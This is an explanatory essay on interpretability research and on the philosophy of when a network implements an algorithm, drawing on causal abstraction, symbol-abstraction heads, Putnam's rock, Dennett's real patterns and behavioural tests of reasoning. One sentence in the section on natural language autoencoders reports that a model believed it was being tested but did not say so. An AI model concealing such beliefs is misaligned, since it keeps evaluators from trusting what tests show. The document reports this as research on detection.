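- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the third token of each example with the first two. If it matches the first, they mark it as A, and if it matches the second, they mark it as B. They do this by copying the position of the matching token instead of its identity.
- *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, predict whether the next item should be an A or a B.
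- *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

The hardest thing to show is that the early heads carry a role, such as A, and not a word, such as "cat". Yang and colleagues used a clever pair of prompts for this. Here is a version with one complete example instead of two:

- cat dog cat, red sun (form ABA, answer "red")
- dog cat cat, sun red (form ABB, answer "red")

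Both examples have "cat" in third place, and both prompts have the same answer. If the early heads carried only the word, copying their activity at that "cat" from the second prompt to the first would change nothing. If they carry the word's role, the model should treat the first prompt as ABB and change its answer to "sun", which is not the right answer to either prompt.

Patching shifted the model's answers in this direction. The effect appeared first in early layers, at the third item of each example, and then in middle layers, at the end of the prompt. When the two prompts differed only in the order of the last two words, which changed the answer but not the form, the effect appeared in later layers. The three stages predict this order.

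The model also needs these heads to answer correctly. As Yang and colleagues switched off the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all the low-scoring heads in the same layers to get the same effect. The symbolic induction heads are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads, as the scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13.

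The roles are not completely abstract, because the outputs of the first two types of head still contain some information about which tokens were in the prompt. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information may explain why models' reasoning, like people's, sometimes depends on irrelevant content. A system could therefore contain heads that respond mostly to form and still give answers that depend on content.

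### How symbol abstraction arises

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on a similar task to find out when such heads develop. To measure whether a network used roles, they took its activity at the third token, subtracted the average activity for an A and added the average for a B, or the reverse. They then counted how often the network gave the answer that the opposite form requires. This *flip rate* should be high if the network represents the role separately from the word.

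It depended strongly on the variety of the training data:

| What they varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |

In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A or only as B during training. When this was true of every token, a network could succeed by learning each token's role. The flip rate fell from 98% to near zero, although the networks still answered almost every ordinary test question correctly, just like networks that had learned the rule. With a small vocabulary, they failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles.

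Networks with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 tokens first reached high accuracy without using roles, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. This delayed change of method is similar to the one in the modular addition network, except that here the first method already worked on new questions.

The design of the network mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, including the use of dot products to compare tokens, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. The same signs of role representation appeared even in networks with only ordinary layers of neurons and no attention. Symbol abstraction therefore doesn't depend on attention heads, where researchers first found it.

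The small transformers also completed the task differently from Llama. They had symbol abstraction heads, but instead of using symbolic induction and retrieval heads, they gradually rotated the vector at the last position, which brought the right token into the part of the vector that determines the output. Both networks can be described as finding the role and then the token with that role, but a description of the circuits after the symbol abstraction heads fits only one of them.

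### How far these findings reach

The largest open model in these studies has 70 billion weights and dates from 2024, and most tasks require a one-token answer. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, are harder to study this way. As Sasaki and colleagues point out, they may spread the relevant information over many generated tokens, so it is unclear where to intervene. None of these circuits comes close to explaining how OpenAI's model found its proofs in 2026. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow.

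A plausible circuit can be misleading even for small tasks. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that common methods, including causal ones, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Sasaki and colleagues did this by comparing rival sets of variables. Nikankin and colleagues compared their chosen neurons with randomly chosen ones, which shows that the chosen neurons matter but doesn't test the heuristic account against the clock account.

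Researchers disagree about how much further this work can go. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main function when their activity is positive and one when it is negative, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Researchers can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer, as the dispute over addition shows.

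Two leading groups have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on breaking models into components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises safety work that could be useful within 18 months and describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

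A newer method translates a model's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a vector of activity in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped Anthropic detect cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. They describe what a vector represents but not how the network computed it. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

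## When a higher-level description is true of a network

To say that a network adds by the clock algorithm is to pair the network's internal states with the steps of that algorithm. Such pairings are easy to invent, so the description must meet some standard to count as true. Philosophers looked for such a standard long before researchers began intervening on the internal states of language models, because the theory that the mind is a program also needs some fact about the brain to make it true that the brain runs one program and not another.

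### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a simple type of program with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates the argument with a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

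Putnam assumed that the rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Let s₁ to s₇ be the rock's conditions during the seven minutes. If "a" means being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "b" means being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, then the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton of this type.

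Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would happen in other circumstances. If the weather had been different at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that isn't on the list. An automaton may have states C and D that this run never reaches, and nothing about the rock corresponds to them. Putnam's pairing therefore matches only one run of the program. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, later defended only the weaker claim that every open system matches a single run over a limited time. That claim isn't a problem here, because a record of one run can't be used to predict what a network will do with a new input.

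But Chalmers found that the reply doesn't go far enough. Imagine two machines that output zero whatever number they receive, though one first works out whether the number is prime. Suppose the simpler machine also has a memory that records every input, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each sequence of inputs leaves a different record, so we can label each record with the state the prime tester would be in after those inputs. The labels are then right for every possible input, and the simple machine counts as testing for primes.

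To rule this out, Chalmers required a program's state to have several parts, each located in its own region of the object, so that each can change independently. Very few objects have parts that affect one another in the right way. The remaining false cases are imaginary machines that grow enormously fast, such as one that mimics a three-part program and triples in size at every step. Chalmers also warned that the requirement becomes trivial if an "arbitrary global mapping" of the whole object can determine the value of each part.

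### Causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines what it means for the causes in a network and an algorithm to match. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for example by fixing the variable at a chosen value.

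Let L be the network and H the algorithm. The definition uses two translations: τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Lᵢ is the network after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. Intervening on the network and translating the result must therefore give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

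In the strictest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none. A function called the alignment map matches the states of each group to the values of its variable.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in children and animals. Given two pairs of objects, the subject has to say whether the pairs agree, meaning that both are equal or both are unequal. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not succeeded. The obvious algorithm has three steps:

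1. Set B₁ to 1 if x₁ = x₂, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if x₃ = x₄, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer "agree" if B₁ = B₂, and "disagree" otherwise.

The network has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output neuron. Its first layer consists of two copies of the two-neuron equality detector:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let d₁ = h₁ + h₂ be the difference within the first pair and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ the difference within the second. The next layer computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂. The output neuron gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its output is

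y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

An output of zero means "agree" and a positive output means "disagree". The alignment map pairs B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and B₁ is 1 when these two neurons have equal activity. The map pairs B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way. No variable corresponds to the second layer.

One test of the map uses 0, 0, 1, 0 as the base input and 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source. The network runs on the base, but with h₁ and h₂ set to the values they have when it runs on the source. The corresponding intervention runs the algorithm on the base with B₁ set to its value from the source.

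| | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | disagree | 1, 0 | disagree |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | disagree | 0, 1 | disagree |
| Base after the swap | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | agree | 0, 0 | agree |

The network outputs "disagree" for both inputs, but after the swap it outputs "agree", as the algorithm predicts. If h₁ and h₂ had encoded a provisional final answer instead of the relation within the first pair, the output after the swap would still have been "disagree".

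The 16 possible binary inputs give 256 ways to choose a base and a source for this swap, and the network matches the algorithm in all of them. Researchers call the proportion of matches the *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that if the base and the source are always the same input, this measure only compares the network's ordinary outputs with the algorithm's. Using a different input as the source also tests the intermediate steps.

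### A description holds over a domain

The network also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1, and gives the wrong answer for some of them. In the input 200, 0, 1, 0, both pairs are unequal, so they agree. But d₁ is 200 and d₂ is 1, so y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network outputs "disagree".

This happens whenever both differences are above zero and one is more than 199 times the other. If d₁ is the larger, y is positive when d₁ − d₂ > 0.99d₁ + 0.99d₂, which simplifies to d₁ > 199d₂. The network passes on how far apart the members of a pair are, not just whether they are equal, as the algorithm does. When the inputs are all zeros and ones, every unequal pair has the same difference, so the extra information has no effect.

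The description "it checks whether the pairs agree" is therefore true of this network for whole numbers from 0 to 199, but false for real numbers in general. Changing the weights from −0.99 to −0.999 raises the limit from 199 to 1,999. No weight removes the limit, because at exactly −1 the network outputs "agree" for every input.

A researcher could instead choose a description that includes the errors: the network answers "agree" if both pairs are equal, or if both are unequal and neither difference is more than 199 times the other. This description is true for all real numbers but more complicated. Geiger and colleagues suggest that in such cases the simpler, less accurate algorithm may explain more. The simpler algorithm also lets a researcher say that the network misrepresents a pair, which makes no sense if the description counts everything the network does as correct.

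### Recoding the network's activity

People set the weights in this example by hand. In a network trained on the same task, Geiger and others could not find separate groups of neurons for B₁ and B₂. But they found both variables after rotating the coordinates of a layer's activity, so that each variable corresponded to certain directions instead of certain neurons. The method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to look for a rotation under which swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

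Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible recoding of the network's state before they apply the strict definition. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the recoded network. For large language models, the match is only partial, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as approximate causal abstraction.

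Whether a higher-level description is true of a network depends largely on which recodings are allowed. Consider a second circuit for the task of comparing pairs, with two components. D₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 otherwise. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, with 1 for "agree". Neither component records whether the second pair is equal, but D₁ and D₂ have the same value exactly when it is. A recoding can therefore define B₂ as 1 if D₁ = D₂, and under that recoding the circuit implements the three-step algorithm.

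This is artificial, because to change B₁ without changing B₂, a researcher has to set D₁ and also rewire D₂ to compute something else. Geiger and colleagues still accept the circuit as an implementation, because the recoding lets a researcher fully control it in the algorithm's terms. They add that a true claim of this kind may explain very little.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how little. If the recoding can be any reversible function of a layer's activity, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task, given four further conditions:

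- The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Some activity in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions. The second condition plays the same role as Chalmers's input memory. If every input produces different activity in a layer, a complicated enough function can compute from that activity whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the inverse function can produce activity that leads to the right output. This recoding is an arbitrary global mapping of the layer, which is what Chalmers warned against.

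The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. For the task of comparing pairs, they used small networks that took lists of real numbers as input. When the maps were rotations, interchange intervention accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stopped keeping the two comparisons separate. A flexible non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, which removed the evidence for that conclusion. The most flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy even for networks with random weights.

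They then tested language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. Non-linear maps reached 100% before any training for models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task.

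A model with random weights doesn't compute who received the mango, so a perfect score must come from the map. The map learned the task during the search and used the model's activity as a record of the sentence. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only rotations may miss an algorithm that the network encodes in some other way, but if they allow any map, they can find any algorithm in any network. In practice, even non-linear maps can fail to find a proposed algorithm. On the pairs task, one that copies the first object to an internal variable stayed at about 50% with such maps, probably because they were still not flexible enough.

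### Many explanations of one network

Problems can also arise from sources other than unusual maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list its possible explanations instead of searching for a good one.

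In one study, researchers removed different sets of neurons and connections from a neural network and checked whether the remaining circuit still computed XOR. In 85 cases, it did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, proposing two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables when activations were swapped between inputs. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The mappings used the neurons' activations directly, without rotation or other recoding.

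As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping to an algorithm. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in where they locate it. XOR also has only four inputs, so there are very few facts to test an explanation against. When the researchers trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, but nobody has shown that this leaves only one explanation.

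More than one description of a network can be true at once. Chalmers pointed out that a computer can run two programs at the same time, and that an observer can choose which one to describe but not whether the computer runs them. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata at once, which might then have different minds. Having several true descriptions is harmless for a claim such as "it adds", but becomes a problem when a researcher presents one of them as *the* way the network works.

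### Which maps to allow

One response is to allow only rotations and similar linear maps, because the next layer can directly use a variable that lies along a direction but would need further computation to use one that only a complicated function can extract. The results of Sutter and colleagues give this restriction some support. In the 410-million-weight model, the score for linear maps roughly followed the model's own ability and came close to perfect only after full training, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

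A linear map such as a rotation may also learn part of the task, since Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. They can be too strict as well. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its order of magnitude to store the symbol's position. No rotation separates the symbols in such a network. Geiger and colleagues know of no similar case in a pretrained large language model.

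Another response is to require simplicity. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the mapping from the system's physical states to the pattern. Putnam's rock fails this test. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the point with a list of whole numbers, which "runs" any program if someone pairs the number N with the program's Nth step. Writing out the pairing requires listing every step of the computation, so the numbers contribute nothing.

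Simplicity works well for ruling out such extreme cases, but less well for choosing between explanations of similar complexity. Méloux and colleagues ask whether anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. In their experiments, selecting the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one candidate.

The most useful requirement is that a description predict what happens on inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues learned their non-linear maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps worked on new sentences with those names, but interchange intervention accuracy was low when the sentences used a different set. A model that represents the order of the names should represent it for "Ngozi" and "Pavel" as well as for "Juana" and "Kristi".

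Geiger and colleagues make the same demand of psychologists. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, then the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite evidence that such predictions work for language models. Researchers used linear maps to locate a model's internal variables, and could then predict its answers to altered questions. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered question gave the price in Turkish lira.

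They distinguish implementing an algorithm from being explained by it. A network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two match, with any recoding allowed. Whether the algorithm explains the network depends on whether it helps predict new behaviour. Chalmers would rather exclude false implementations from the start, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each step, but he left the details open. The two positions lead to much the same test of whether a chatbot really adds, because even a random network could count as adding in the broadest sense of "implements".

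### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a criterion for when a pattern is really present in data, which combines simplicity and prediction. His example is a set of images, each made of 900 dots. A program drew the same row of black bars in every image and then added a different amount of noise to each. Sending an image dot by dot takes 900 bits. The bars are a real pattern in the image if sending "black bars, ten dots wide" with a list of exceptions takes fewer bits.

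If the noise flips a share p of the dots, the exceptions need on average about 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits:

| Dots flipped | 1% | 10% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits for the exceptions | 73 | 422 | 730 | 823 | 900 |

Describing the bars shortens the message by most of its length at 1% noise, but not at all at 50%, when the bars are no longer there. In between, the pattern is real but imperfect, and two people could reasonably prefer different descriptions, one simpler and one with fewer exceptions. Geometry Matters explains that the criterion only requires the shorter description to exist, whether or not anyone finds it.

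According to McAllister, Dennett's two criteria are economy and projectability. A pattern is projectable if it continues to hold outside the data it was drawn from. A description of a network is real in this sense if it predicts what the network will do, including on new inputs, more economically than the full details would.

The criterion is suitable for networks if the data include the results of interventions as well as the network's ordinary outputs, and if the description length includes the alignment map. A rotation takes few bits to describe compared with a non-linear map that contains a solution to the task, and Putnam's pairing is as long as the run it describes. In principle, this measures a map's complexity and its errors on the same scale, in bits, but in practice the result depends on the language in which people write their descriptions. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers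 tried similar measures in an older debate about classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity, without settling it.

### "Adder" and "pattern matcher" as descriptions of one system

The network that learned to add modulo 113 has 12,769 possible input pairs, and a table of its answers would need about 87,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer. The short sentence "It adds modulo 113" can replace nearly the whole table, so the network is an adder by Dennett's criterion.

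"Each neuron matches a template" is also true, but it is true whatever the network has learned, so it doesn't predict any of the network's answers. Predicting them requires listing the templates, which makes the description as long as the details it was supposed to replace.

A more specific description does much better. It treats a neuron's response as a wave, and needs only three numbers, the wave's frequency and the values of the two inputs at which it peaks, to predict the response to all 12,769 input pairs. This is a real pattern too. It also predicts things that "it adds" cannot, such as which wrong answers become more likely when a researcher removes one of the frequencies. The two descriptions are compatible because the network uses the waves to add.

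GPT-J is a less clear case because it gets about a fifth of its sums wrong. A table of its answers to the 10,000 sums would take about 76,000 bits. "It adds", with a list of the errors, takes about 22,000, assuming that the wrong answers fall in the same range as the right ones. So "it adds" describes a real but noisy pattern in GPT-J's behaviour. A better description would also predict the errors. Between the clock and the heuristics, the better description is the one that shortens the list of exceptions more without being longer itself.

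Sometimes the better description credits the network with a less sophisticated method. When Qwen3-4B-Base compares two nearly equal lengths, the description "it converts the units and compares" barely shortens an account of its answers, while "it favours the larger numeral and the larger unit" is short and predicts many of its mistakes.

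## The behaviour of the whole system

Most people who call a chatbot a pattern matcher, or deny that it is one, judge it by its answers and have never examined its internal workings. But different mechanisms can produce the same answers. A cash register that looks up every sum, for example, prints the same receipts as one that adds. Behaviour can still be good evidence about a mechanism, but only when combined with some assumption about what kind of machine produced it.

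### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation entirely by lookup. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour and keep those in which one speaker always replies sensibly. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next reply.

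The machine would pass any hour-long test of conversation. Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the only intelligence behind its replies belongs to the programmers. He was arguing against the view that being intelligent just means being able to reply sensibly. If he is right, intelligence also depends on how a system produces its replies.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the person makes 50 remarks and chooses each from only 100 possibilities, the conversation can take 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different courses. The machine needs a reply for each one, which is far more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe.

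Block replied that a definition of intelligence has to be correct for every conceivable machine, including physically impossible ones. That answers the objection if the question is how to define intelligence, but someone who wants to know how an actual chatbot works can take its size into account.

### What limited storage rules out

A model with 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, holds about 1.1 trillion bits. Suppose it is asked to add pairs of ten-digit numbers chosen at random. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs, so even if one bit were enough to store an answer, the model could hold fewer than one answer in 70 million. If it gets most of a random sample right, it must be building its answers from parts that many sums share, rather than retrieving stored sums.

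This argument doesn't identify the parts, which could be the steps of column addition, waves or a large set of heuristics. It also doesn't work for small tasks. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and a table of all the products would take about 16 million bits, a tiny fraction of the same model's size. A perfect score could therefore come from lookup. To learn more from behaviour, researchers have to use larger problems or study which mistakes a system makes.

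### Matching fragments of a computation

Dziri, Lu and colleagues did both in *Faith and Fate* (2023), when GPT-4 was the leading model. They used three kinds of multi-step problem: multiplying long numbers, working out from clues who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest total without picking two adjacent numbers. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

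They then trained GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps didn't fix this. Neither did training it for much longer, which they tried in the hope that it would suddenly generalise as the modular addition network had. One of these longer runs cost $50,000.

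To explain the pattern, Dziri and colleagues broke each problem into its steps. For 7 × 49, the steps are 7 × 9 = 63, write 3 and carry 6, then 7 × 4 = 28, add the 6 to get 34, and write 343. A model trained on 7 × 29 has already seen the first part of this computation with the same numbers. They found that such fragments were much more common in the training data for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that the models match fragments of computations seen in training instead of learning the general procedure. This idea is narrower than coverage because the fragments recur unchanged, while coverage also allows one fragment to stand in for another.

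The link between frequency and success is only a correlation, which could arise because simple computations are both more common in training and easier to carry out. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' internal activity, so they couldn't test their explanation by intervening on it. Another finding is harder to reconcile with a general procedure. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. In those cases the written steps can't have produced the answer in the way they appear to.

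They also gave a theoretical reason to expect failure on long problems. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and nothing repairs the mistakes, the chance that n steps are all correct is (1 − ε)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, this chance is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500.

Newer systems keep errors from accumulating by checking their work. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents began writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and finished it in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, and the agents checked one another's statements. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the result isn't evidence of discovery, but the agents couldn't have completed a proof of that length if errors simply accumulated. Dziri and colleagues had themselves suggested combining transformers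 with planning and with methods that revise a first attempt.

### Common answers and rare ones

The counting test described earlier comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 did far better on lists of 30 letters than on lists of 29. A system that answered "30" for every list of roughly that length would score 100% on lists of 30 and zero on lists of 29, so GPT-4's 97% score on lists of 30 doesn't mean that it counted well up to 30.

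The same work tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the original was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The rule for decoding each letter is the same in both cases, so this is content-sensitivity in the sense defined earlier. Favouring likely sentences helps when a message is damaged and the reader has to guess at missing letters, but it is harmful when the message is intact and the sentence is strange.

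McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests later in 2024 with o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better on many tasks, especially on rare versions of common ones, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the answer was a likely piece of text. A current model can avoid this problem by running a short program that counts the letters.

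### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in newer models. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the days make sense without the horse's name.

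Nine models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, while a group of 100 people averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered versions, the model answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

The researchers also tested whether the models had memorised the riddles, by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. These are the results for five of the nine models:

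| | Riddles nearly memorised | Correct on riddles | Correct on altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |

Across all the models, the better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Template matching predicts this result, since the altered version closely resembles a stored riddle and the model gives that riddle's answer. A table would have no entry for the new wording, so strict lookup doesn't predict the result.

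Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception, had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still got most of the altered versions right, so memorising a riddle doesn't make the mistake inevitable. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the altered versions than GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from the year before. None of the models used extended reasoning, and the study didn't test any models from the GPT-6 generation.

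The comparison with people is not quite even. Each person answered three riddles and three altered versions in mixed order, and so could notice that some questions had no trick, while the models saw every question on its own. Someone who asks how a cowboy could possibly leave on Monday also seems to be asking a riddle, so it is reasonable to guess that they want the trick. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this guess may be statistically rational, but reply that a model that makes it is still going by how the question looks rather than what it requires. I think this describes the mechanism correctly, but it makes the mistake look less like an inability to reason.

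### Everyday problems that people also get wrong

Studdiford and Lupyan compared 142 people with 46 language models on problems that have no familiar answer to recite. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday events, such as what happens to a glass when someone bumps the table, and offered two answers to each. Half the formats asked for the outcome and half for the cause.

People got only 71% right on average, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy changed with details that should not matter. Gemma 4 12B, the Google model whose answers best matched people's, had an accuracy of 61% and found the same kinds of question difficult. In this table, a positive margin means that the model preferred the right answer:

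| Question | People correct | Gemma's average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Compass direction of a nearby object, such as a painting | 58% | −7.3 |
| Compass direction of a distant place, such as Milwaukee | 64% | −2.5 |
| Whether a nearby object is in front, behind or to one side | 67% | 1.3 |
| Whether a distant place is in front, behind or to one side | 75% | 4.5 |

Across the 11 categories and two formats, the correlation between people's accuracy and the model's margin was 0.89. People and models also answered individual questions similarly. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns the stove on, both say that the soup gets warmer. They often say the same when the soup is on the table, where it should get colder. When the item on the table was coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

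Carelessness doesn't explain these errors well. When people in a second group were later shown the questions they had missed, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them. Simple word associations also don't fully explain why the models' answers match people's, because they still predicted people's answers after Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the word sequences were and the probability GPT-2 assigned to the text.

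They then tried to find which parts of the models were responsible. The parts they studied are attention heads, although they sometimes call them neurons. They used the patching test described earlier to separate content-sensitive heads from form-sensitive ones. The activity of the content-sensitive heads predicted people's accuracy on new questions better than that of the form-sensitive heads.

Switching heads off gave stronger evidence. Gemma's answers quickly became less like people's when the content-sensitive heads were switched off. Switching off the form-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The results were similar on average across 15 models and on a new set of questions that differed only in irrelevant content.

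The content-sensitive heads also mattered more for accuracy than the randomly chosen heads, so they do more than add human-like mistakes to an otherwise sound method. This could be partly because they tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. The randomly chosen heads were not matched by layer. A comparison with equally early heads would show how much of the effect depends on content.

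The strongest models resembled people less because they avoided many of the usual mistakes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, both well above the people. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine the inside of these models. They suspect that the models have learned which abstractions suit a given task rather than become more abstract overall, but their experiments don't settle this.

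### If people fail the same tests

Critics often argue that language models are not reasoning, because a real reasoner would ignore irrelevant content and the models don't. Studdiford and Lupyan object that the same argument would show that people don't reason either.

One could accept that conclusion for everyday judgments. Studdiford and Lupyan come close to doing so, although they don't deny that people can form abstract models of the world. They point out that most everyday problems are open-ended and that the details usually matter, so a mind that ignored them would often do worse. The stew question may be an example, since someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove naturally assumes that the stove has something to do with the stew.

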